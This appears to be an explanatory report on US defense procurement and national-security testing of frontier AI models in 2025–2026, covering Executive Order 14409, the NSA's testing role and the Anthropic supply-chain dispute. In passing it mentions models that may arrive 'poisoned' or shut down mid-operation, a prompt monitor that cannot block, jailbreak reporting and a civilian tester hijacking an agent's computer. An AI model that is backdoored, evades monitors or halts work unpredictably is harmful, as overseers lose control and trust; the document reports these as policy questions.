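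Anthropic was working with federal agencies by mid-2024. When it announced its Pentagon contract a year later, it presented its "strict usage policies" as a reason to trust Claude with sensitive work. According to *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, the contract had no clause permitting all lawful uses. The Pentagon later asked for one, which led to a public break with Anthropic. xAI mentioned no limits on use in its two announcements of its government business.

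### Government versions of the models

A government version of a model can differ from the public one in where it runs, who may use it and what it refuses to do. The Pentagon grades cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 covers sensitive unclassified information, and Levels 6 and 7 cover classified networks.

ChatGPT Gov differs from the commercial product mainly in hosting. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Gov* (2025), agencies run it in their own Microsoft cloud, so they can manage security and privacy themselves. Its features and usage policies are much the same as those of the business version. OpenAI for Government, the program that OpenAI launched with its Pentagon contract, also offers custom models for national security "on a limited basis" and information about coming products so that agencies can plan ahead. This is a mild form of privileged access that agencies get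 through the sales relationship rather than through testing.

Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that Google's Gemini for Government was the first product on the GenAI.mil portal, where it runs at Level 5.

xAI (2025) announced its government business in July 2025, promising custom models for specific missions, engineers with security clearances, and versions for classified networks "soon". That December, xAI's *Supporting the DOW's mission with AI* (2025) added that military users would get live information from the social network X, and that a family of models adapted for government would support classified operations. Neither announcement mentions models refusing requests.

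Claude Gov is the clearest case of a lab changing a model's behavior for security agencies. Anthropic limits it to agencies that work in classified environments, and Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) reported that it can run at the top-secret level. Anthropic built it to understand intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and important foreign languages better than the public models do, and to "refuse less when engaging with classified information". The last change is sensible because intelligence analysts routinely read classified documents, which a public model may refuse to process because they look like leaks.

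Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models but does not name an outside tester. Claude Gov's refusals differ from those of the public Claude, so a government test of the public model would not show how Claude Gov behaves. If CAISI tests only the public release, the version the military uses may have had no independent civilian test.

*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated OpenAI contract released by the government contained a clause seeking "minimal refusal rates." A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document was the signed version but withdrew the confirmation within hours. OpenAI said that it had rejected the language and that the Pentagon had agreed to remove it. None of the released documents is labeled a draft, and The Intercept had requested only final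 versions. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause, which indicates that it wanted a model that rarely refuses requests.

Hosting also affects what a lab can know about how its model is used. In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that US Central Command had used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know whether the military had used the company's tools in one strike when Bloomberg later asked him about it.

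### Classified networks and GenAI.mil in 2026

In early 2026, Claude Gov was the only one of these models running on classified networks, according to thezvi. OpenAI and xAI had signed contracts, but their models were not ready. OpenAI's deal came on February 27, as the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic collapsed. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees the government was willing to let the company build its own "safety stack", a layered system of safeguards.

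The amended contract places OpenAI engineers inside the military to help personnel use the system. They can be posted to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct American forces in each region. The contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which the government redacted in full. The documents released so far for Google and xAI contain no such section, but The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified-network agreements.

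On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their technology on classified networks, and it added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). The full list in the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* is:

- SpaceX, which now includes xAI;
- OpenAI;
- Google;
- Reflection, a fairly new AI developer;
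- NVIDIA, best known for AI chips;
- Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, which all run large cloud services.

All eight companies will work at Levels 6 and 7, for "lawful operational use". The change may be smaller than the list suggests. The Pentagon did not disclose what it was paying, and an official told reporters that some companies had active contracts while others were still waiting for formal ones. The San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* noted that Amazon and Microsoft had worked on classified systems for years, and that it was unclear how much the agreements changed for them. In July, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) sent the Pentagon a letter that raised, among other issues, how it informs Congress and the public about its use of these tools.

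The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that relying on a single company would have been irresponsible. Having several suppliers protects the military if one fails or withdraws. It also weakens each lab's bargaining position, since the department can more easily replace a company that insists on a limit. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that, as of September 11, the department expected to finish moving its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October and had begun to deploy frontier models tuned for military use.

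The military gets most of its access to AI models for unclassified work through GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025 with only Gemini. Officials had planned to add Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, but Claude lost its place because of the dispute. ChatGPT Mil and Grok joined on August 31, 2026, both for work up to Level 5. ChatGPT Mil keeps the department's data inside its own environment, and OpenAI does not train on it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*.

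GenAI.mil's user count rose from 1.3 million at the start of May to almost 1.7 million by July 2 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). It was still about 1.7 million two months later. These counts exaggerate how much people rely on the platform. In May the department reported "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months, an average of roughly 15 to 75 for each of the 1.3 million users, or at most about one every two days. Some people plainly use it far more than that, which means many others have barely tried it.

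### Could the money make a lab dependent?

In June 2025 OpenAI reported annualized revenue of $10 billion, which is its recent revenue projected over a full year. If OpenAI received the full $200 million from its contract over two years, that would be $100 million a year, or 1% of its annualized revenue. The $2 million that the government obligated at signing was 0.02%.

The same sum would weigh more heavily on a smaller company:

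| Lab's annualized revenue | Share supplied by $100 million a year |
|---|---|
| $500 million | 20% |
| $1 billion | 10% |
| $10 billion (OpenAI, June 2025) | 1% |
| $50 billion | 0.2% |

The bottom row is the better guide to the leading labs in late 2026 because they have grown since mid-2025. A company with tens of billions in revenue could lose such a contract without much financial damage, while one with a few hundred million could come to depend on it if the Pentagon paid the full amount.

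The labs' low prices for government customers also suggest that they want something other than immediate revenue. In September 2025 the GSA (2025) announced that civilian agencies could use Grok for 18 months for 42 cents per organization. An earlier GSA (2025) deal had priced Claude at $1, and OpenAI has offered governments ChatGPT with no license fee. The labs may expect to charge much more later.

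The calculation leaves out any such later sales, whatever the Pentagon pays under the 2026 agreements, and production work that could follow the prototypes. The Bulletin counted more than $5.8 billion that the Defense Department had earmarked in the last fiscal year for work with nine notable AI companies. That total mixes firms that won awards from the CDAO with firms that own large stakes in them, so dividing it by nine wouldn't give a good estimate of what a typical lab earns. It does show that the defense market is much larger than the prototype contracts. A lab that planned around that market could come to depend on it before the money arrived.

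### What labs gain besides money

A defense contract gives a lab credibility with other customers. A bank or hospital deciding whether to trust a model with private records may be reassured that the Pentagon has cleared it for sensitive information.

The contract also gives a lab knowledge that its competitors can't buy. Anthropic planned to build prototypes tuned on the Defense Department's own data, and engineers who work beside military users learn which features those users need. Anthropic also said it would work with defense experts to anticipate how adversaries might misuse AI. Threat briefings may help a lab design better safeguards for its public models, and they can also help it win the next contract.

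Suppliers also gain influence over policy. Google agreed to "inform" the Pentagon's strategy on frontier AI, and all four labs agreed to give feedback on how the department adopts it. The Brennan Center warns that AI companies are playing a larger role in setting policy on how the government buys, tests and oversees products they have a financial stake in. A company that advises its customer on how to judge AI can favor testing methods that suit its own models.

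Finally, companies evidently think political goodwill is worth paying for. The nine companies in the Bulletin's analysis raised their spending on defense lobbying from about $650,000 to $7.7 million in a decade. Between 2022 and 2024, they and their employees also increased their campaign contributions to the members of Congress who control Pentagon policy by about 60%.

Losing the government's goodwill can hurt a lab more than losing a contract. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms for classified work, Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. A federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the designation was unlawful. Anthropic's refusal showed that a lab could turn down the money and other benefits, but Google, OpenAI and xAI soon signed agreements for the same classified networks.

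## How testing and procurement came to share rules, agencies and models

Since October 2024, American presidents have used the same documents to order the testing of frontier models and their adoption by the military. At first, a civilian center in the Commerce Department led the testing. By the fall of 2026, the NSA was responsible for deciding which models needed extra scrutiny for hacking ability, and the Pentagon official who oversees the military's AI office had the job of building a system for labs to report their failures.

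### Testing and adoption in the same documents

AI testing and defense procurement were linked before today's models existed. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired, urged the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be ready to use AI widely by 2025 and to build up their testing, with standards and tools from NIST. The commission was worried about China's progress, and it thought that commanders would not rely on systems whose behavior nobody could vouch for. The tests were meant to show the agencies buying a system whether it would work in the field.

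President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, signed on October 24, 2024, added tests for dangers to the public. It made CAISI the government's main contact with AI companies for voluntary testing before and after release, and gave the center 180 days to seek tests of at least two unreleased frontier models. It required the NSA to develop rapid classified tests of how much a model could speed up cyberattacks, and the Energy Department to do similar work on nuclear and radiological risks. The memorandum also directed defense and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to make it easier for companies new to government contracting to compete.

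Biden separated safety testing from procurement testing on paper. CAISI was not to judge whether a model suited the government's own national-security work. That was up to the agencies that wanted to use the model, which could run their own tests before its public release to decide whether to buy it. The NSA had both roles, since it was to test models for dangerous hacking abilities and could also test them as a prospective user.

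The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which the law firm Spencer Fane describes as explicitly deregulatory, still covered both AI safety testing and defense procurement. CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national-security risks, with help from agencies with expertise in cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear threats. The plan also called for faster adoption of AI in the Defense Department, secure data centers for military and intelligence use, and agreements giving the Pentagon priority access to computing power in an emergency.

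AI safety testing and defense procurement can remain separate even when one document covers both. Any president setting policy on AI and national security would have reason to address both, and a civilian agency still led testing for public hazards in 2024 and 2025.

### The dispute over who should test

That arrangement came under pressure in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. In early May, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026), officials were discussing a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. One source told Axios that the plan predated Mythos. The day after the report, CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

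A week later, The Washington Post reported that Commerce officials were resisting a White House proposal to put an AI evaluation center inside the intelligence community, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Several people familiar with the matter said the NSA was already testing Mythos by then. Officials were also circulating draft language on the government's ability to use private technology without conditions from the seller, so rules for testing and buying models were under discussion in the same weeks.

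Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, thought it would be "insane" not to give the NSA access to the most capable hacking tools, but he also wanted a role for Commerce. He was arguing for access, and an agency can have early access to a model without leading the tests. Later in May, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) reported that the administration's plans appeared to go further and favor the intelligence community as the lead tester.

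### Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. In its opening statement of purpose, which links security to adoption, the administration says it will work with industry to ensure that "the best and most secure technology is deployed rapidly" against threats to the country.

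Section 2 covers the defense of computer networks. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a civilian agency in the Department of Homeland Security, is to help government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, obtain better security tools. These include covered frontier models where appropriate. The "covered frontier model" label therefore marks a model both as capable enough at hacking to warrant early review and as one that public bodies may want for their own protection.

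The Treasury is also to set up a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and industry to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute patches.

Section 3(a) sets up the classified benchmark, a standard group of tests for measuring models' cyber abilities. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had 60 days to develop it and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. They had to consult the Commerce Department, through the head of NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

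The next sentence says, "Such a determination shall be made by the Director of NSA", but it is less clear which determination this means. It could be what the threshold is, whether a particular model crosses it, or when the agencies should share their assessments with developers and researchers, which the order mentions just before. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) adopts the third reading. Tech Policy Press adopts the second, in which the director makes the final decision on each model. The second reading fits the order as a whole best, because somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else.

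Before deciding, the director must consult the national cyber director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of CISA and, as appropriate, other defense officials. Commerce is not on this list, so its officials have a right to be consulted on the design of the benchmark but not on the result for any given model.

Under the voluntary process in Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is likely to be covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". If a lab planned to give a model to selected banks and utilities on September 1, the government could have it from August 2. The public release may come much later, as the order sets no limit on the time between the two releases. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security,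 Early Government Access* (2026) also notes that the order envisages a narrow release first.

The government's access is subject to requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property and "use". The order does not define permitted use or explicitly limit the access to testing. The lab and the government then choose the trusted partners together, with the stated aim of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure.

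Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Officials therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority for a licensing scheme, but the clause does not ban licensing, and Congress or a later president could still create such a scheme.

Labs can decline to share a model early but cannot opt out of the benchmark (Breaking Defense, 2026). The NSA could presumably test a model after its release, as any customer can, and designate it then.

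| Agency | Benchmark and framework | Decision that a model is covered | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA | Helps design both | Director decides | Spies on foreign networks and protects sensitive American ones |
| CISA | Helps design both | Consulted | Protects civilian networks |
| Treasury | Helps design both | No role named | Runs the clearinghouse for software flaws |
| Commerce, through NIST | Consulted | No role named | Tests models through CAISI and promotes American industry |

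### The NSA as tester, judge and user

The NSA helps write the test, its director decides which models have met the threshold, and the agency can use those models itself. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls putting an intelligence agency in the lead on evaluating commercial AI "a significant institutional choice".

The NSA wants to use AI labs' models itself. "We want access to all the models", its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). "Access" could mean using a model through the lab's own service, running a copy on a government network, or testing it for security. A national-security directive issued in the same month as the order had told defense and intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models available to their personnel without delay. Kosiba did not disclose which models the agency was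 using or whether any lab had given it an unreleased one, but the New York Times had reported that the agency was already trying out Mythos, both to test the defenses of American military networks and to see how well it found weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

Designation opens the period of early access, so an agency that wants models early has a reason to set the threshold low and designate too many. That would take up more of the labs' time but result in more testing. The same interest could do more harm once the NSA has the model. A tester concerned only with public safety would want the lab to restrict a dangerous hacking ability as far as possible, while an intelligence agency might want the lab to preserve it in the government's copy. The NSA might also be slow to report a flaw that its own hackers could use. There is no public evidence that it has acted on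 these incentives, but outsiders would struggle to detect it because the threshold and tests are classified.

The NSA has a reason to test honestly because its defensive mission includes protecting military networks, which a foreign hacker could attack using a poorly guarded American model. The order leaves the agency to balance its two missions internally.

### The framework of August 2026

The White House finished the voluntary framework by the deadline in Trump's order, at the start of August, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, which the White House still withheld. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official told Axios (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

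What the public knows comes mostly from people who attended a White House meeting with companies on August 4. They described these terms to Axios' *Scoop* (2026):

- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art abilities and national-security risks. The framework clearly defines neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national security risk".
- Open models, which anyone can download and modify, are excluded.
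- During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
- Officials from various parts of the administration take part in the review, with no single office in charge.

The officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. This makes sense for a safety test, because results from an early prototype may not apply to the product, and it also gives the government something closer to a working tool.

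The exclusion of open models is hard to justify on safety grounds. If anything, early testing matters more for them, because a lab cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. With a closed model, the lab can still add safeguards after release or cut off an abusive customer.

The logs are a real protection, since they could show whether an agency had used a model for anything besides testing. Their value depends on who may read them, and the leaked details don't include that.

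Companies had more say in the framework than the public did. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 9 that they received a draft and returned edits. When officials presented the final version in early August, however, they did not let attendees scan or photograph it, so companies were working largely from memory. The final copy had no process for publicly reporting incidents caused by unreleased models. Sources said it was still unclear which models counted, and one summed up the government's definition of a new frontier model as "you know what I mean". They said it was also unclear how a lab should approach the government and who would review its models.

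CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. By then, federal agencies faced a lawsuit related to it, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026). It was also uncertain whether the program had begun. Kosiba's remarks in late August did not establish that it was fully operational or that any lab had supplied a model through it.

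While the White House worked with companies on secret safety measures, large technology firms pitched ideas to keep federal contracts flowing, according to *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026). A lab that sells to the government has an interest in how the government's safety rules affect those sales.

The government's purchasing power could also make a voluntary program hard to refuse. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) argues that leading developers could hardly stay out if agencies came to expect participation from companies seeking federal money. Smaller companies would be at a disadvantage because they lack the security teams and government contacts needed to hand over an unreleased model safely. This is a prediction, since nothing in the order ties contracts to participation. But labs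 had already seen the Pentagon label Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a disagreement over contract terms, and they could reasonably wonder what would happen if they refused a safety review.

### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29 Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The commitments cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. At the White House that day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive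 order and industry accord*). Four of the six signatories (OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and xAI, through SpaceX) had agreed in May to put their technology on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Trump then created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to put the accord into practice. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who also took over the White House's AI portfolio in October, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*. The official who coordinates the intelligence agencies thus gained a leading role in domestic AI policy. Daws (2026) reported in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body for safety and security standards.

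Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, is one of the vice chairs. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that Michael will build the system labs use to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The Pentagon's AI office has been part of Michael's organization since August 2025, so a lab may have to report a failure to the same official whose staff decide whether to buy its products. That could help the military avoid a faulty model, but it also gives the lab a commercial reason to play down the failure or delay reporting it, even though the task force's leaders have warned that they will not tolerate "delayed notification".

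The task force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI. The period runs until February 12, 2027, so the arrangements were still provisional in early December. At its first official meeting, the task force agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including biosecurity and the control of models. It did not discuss new laws or rules.

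By early November, CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Commerce still held the testing agreements with the labs, but the intelligence chief was leading AI policy and the NSA had the deciding role on cyber risk.

### Should the NSA or a civilian agency lead?

The case for using the NSA is strongest for the kind of test the order assigns to it. Its staff know how foreign intelligence services break into networks, so they can tell whether a model has found a new method or repeated one already in use. They also have clearances and secure facilities, which matter when a stolen copy of the model could be used as a weapon. A review can take at most 30 days, and an agency that had to borrow experts and find a secure room would lose much of that time.

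But civilian testers have done demanding cyber work too. UK AISI ran Mythos 5 through simulated corporate networks, and CAISI found a way to take over the computer that OpenAI's agent was using. These results suggest that a civilian body with good staff can do much of the task. They don't show how much more the NSA could find, because the NSA does not publish comparable work.

A civilian tester can also cover a wider range of risks. The order's benchmark measures only cyber ability, so a model that could help design a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI tests for chemical and biological dangers under its own agreements, and this work requires expertise in biology and chemistry more than in codebreaking.

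Openness is a weaker reason to favor Commerce than it once was. Administration officials told CAISI to pause its public assessments while agencies carried out the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A civilian agency can publish more easily than an intelligence agency, but only if its political superiors allow it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a proposal for strengthening the order, objects to relying entirely on "institutional faith" where verifiable evidence is needed. The same objection applies to both unpublished CAISI evaluations and classified NSA ones.

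The best argument for a civilian lead is that CAISI does not break into foreign networks, so it has no operational use for a model that can. It has a promotional role and relies on defense and intelligence experts, but its staff would gain nothing directly from leaving a dangerous ability in a model.

On balance, the NSA's knowledge is a good reason for it to write and run many of the hacking tests, but not for its director to decide the outcome alone. When the Energy Department's nuclear experts worked with Anthropic, they supplied the warning signs and checked the results, while the company built the classifier. The order could have divided the cyber work similarly, with NSA staff scoring the model and an official from an agency that doesn't use the model for hacking deciding whether it was covered.

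## The Anthropic dispute and the military's terms for buying AI

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over two limits in Anthropic's usage policy. The policy barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system attacks people without a human making the decision. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the government tried to exclude the company from all federal work and much private work. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully.

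The Anthropic dispute was about a sale, not a safety test. It is relevant to testing because labs base some of their limits on their own test results, and because the government's response affected agencies that test models.

### Two limits and a deadline

Judge Rita Lin set out the history, most of it undisputed, in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for military customers was looser than the public one, allowing foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The policy had always prohibited the two uses at issue.

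Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude Gov and had no technical means of enforcing either limit. The model came with a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The limits did not seem to trouble the Pentagon at first. While they were in force, its counterintelligence agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a top-secret facility clearance.

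The dispute began in fall 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on the GenAI.mil portal. The department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept these two. Over the next three months, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

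Amodei gave different reasons for the two limits. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. On surveillance, he worried about the law as well as the model, because AI allows kinds of monitoring that legislators never had in mind. He told Michael that the limits came from Anthropic's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes" and not from doubts about the department's expertise. By that account, Anthropic based at least one of the contract limits on test results.

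On January 9, Hegseth ordered the department to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on February 24, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the language. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the department would be excluding Anthropic as a danger in one case and treating it as too important to lose in the other. Amodei refused publicly on February 26. He had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

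### The February orders and the March designation

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to do so. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would bar military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their defense contracts.

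Agencies acted within days. The National Nuclear Security Administration, Anthropic's partner on the nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause agency-funded work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders. Offices of the Commerce Department, where CAISI sits, removed Anthropic's products from their systems. Lin does not identify the paused nuclear projects, which may or may not have included safety work. But the president's order made no exception for testing, so an agency that wanted to keep evaluating Claude would have had to find its own workaround.

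The formal designation followed on March 3, under two statutes. The older one, section 3252 of Title 10, dates from 2010, when Congress feared that a globalized technology industry had left military networks open to attack. It lets the defense secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national-security systems if an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. A typical case would be a foreign-made component containing hidden malicious code. The department's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile elements. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*, the government had never publicly designated any company under this law.

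The other statute is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Hegseth used the part in section 4713 of Title 41, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Its definition of risk is broader because it covers interference by any person, not only by an adversary. That difference helps explain why two courts ruled differently on the same events.

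Michael gave the justification in a four-page memo dated March 2. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. He wrote that a "potentially manageable" problem had become an unacceptable threat during the negotiations. He cited the company's terms, its "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and a question someone at Anthropic had raised about Claude's use in an operation.

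Under the department's own regulations, the under secretary for intelligence should have written that risk assessment. Instead, Michael, the official negotiating the contract, judged the security of a supplier that had just turned him down. He told the court that a 2025 reorganization had given his office responsibility for supply chain assessments of AI, but the department had not changed the regulation. On March 4, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here".

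### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the government had used two laws. The case under the 2018 act went straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The challenge to section 3252 and the February orders went to Lin's trial court in San Francisco.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | Trial court, San Francisco | Blocks the February orders and the section 3252 designation while the case proceeds |
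| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Declines to suspend the designation under the 2018 act |
| August 27 | Trial court, San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on nearly all its claims |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the designation under the 2018 act, 2–1 |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery, the law firm Jones Walker reports.

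Lin answered that question in August. Anthropic hands over a fixed copy of the model and then cannot access it, change it, shut it down or read what users type. To change how Claude behaves, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no contrary evidence. During the litigation it dropped the claim that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that a future version might arrive "poisoned". It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

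The remaining explanation was the government's distrust of Anthropic, which Lin traced to the company's public criticism. The Northern District of California therefore held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against protected speech. It also held that the government had violated due process by giving Anthropic no chance to respond beforehand. Section 3252 did not apply in any case, because Congress had aimed it at covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its position openly. Hegseth had told congressional committees that no milder measure would work, but he had not discussed any, although the statute required him to. Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and stressed that the Pentagon could choose any AI supplier. Her final order permanently blocks the measures, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying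 Claude*, from the newsletter Popular AI (2026).

Four weeks later Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, reached the opposite result in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). They held that the department "had ample support" for treating continued use of Claude in its systems as a risk under the 2018 act, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Katsas took seriously "the deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the act's definition of a supply chain risk, which she evidently thought Anthropic did not meet.

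The judges drew opposite conclusions from the fact that nobody can fully inspect a large model. Lin reasoned that every supplier's model has this defect, so it cannot justify singling out one supplier. Katsas and Rao suggested at the May hearing that it makes trust in the supplier more important. "This is a fundamental black box", Rao said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their worry is partly justified, because a test covers only the situations that testers think of, but it applies to every supplier. If pre-deployment testing cannot give the Pentagon enough confidence in Claude, it cannot give it enough confidence in the models replacing Claude either, and the department would be relying on its good relations with their makers.

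The appeals ruling has drawn criticism for its reading of the statute. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words described different threats. The trade group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors no longer know what might make them a risk.

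On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not ruled on the request by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the court will probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

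As of the start of December 2026, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors build for it. But under Lin's ruling, civilian agencies may use Claude, and defense contractors may do other business with Anthropic.

### What other labs accepted

At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. The department's May agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, provide for "lawful operational use", which is close to the term Anthropic had refused. But OpenAI says it has its own limits, and two of them sound much like Anthropic's.

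It helps to separate what appears in official documents from what a company says about them.

| Lab | Term | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | Undisputed facts in a court ruling |
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, no high-stakes automated decisions | Company spokesperson's summary |
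| OpenAI | A section on "System Oversight", and company engineers working alongside military users | Released contract papers, with the oversight section fully redacted |
| OpenAI | A clause seeking "minimal refusal rates" | Released contract papers; OpenAI says the Pentagon agreed to remove the clause |
| All eight companies in the May agreements | "Lawful operational use" | Pentagon announcement |

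The wording may explain why the Pentagon accepted restrictions from OpenAI after punishing Anthropic for similar ones. A contract can prohibit surveillance that the law already forbids, or autonomous weapons wherever military policy already requires human control. Such a clause gives the supplier grounds to complain if the military breaks the rules, but it adds no new rule, and it loosens whenever the law or policy does. An outright ban on mass surveillance of Americans would hold even if Congress made more of it lawful. The spokesperson's summary is consistent with either kind of clause.

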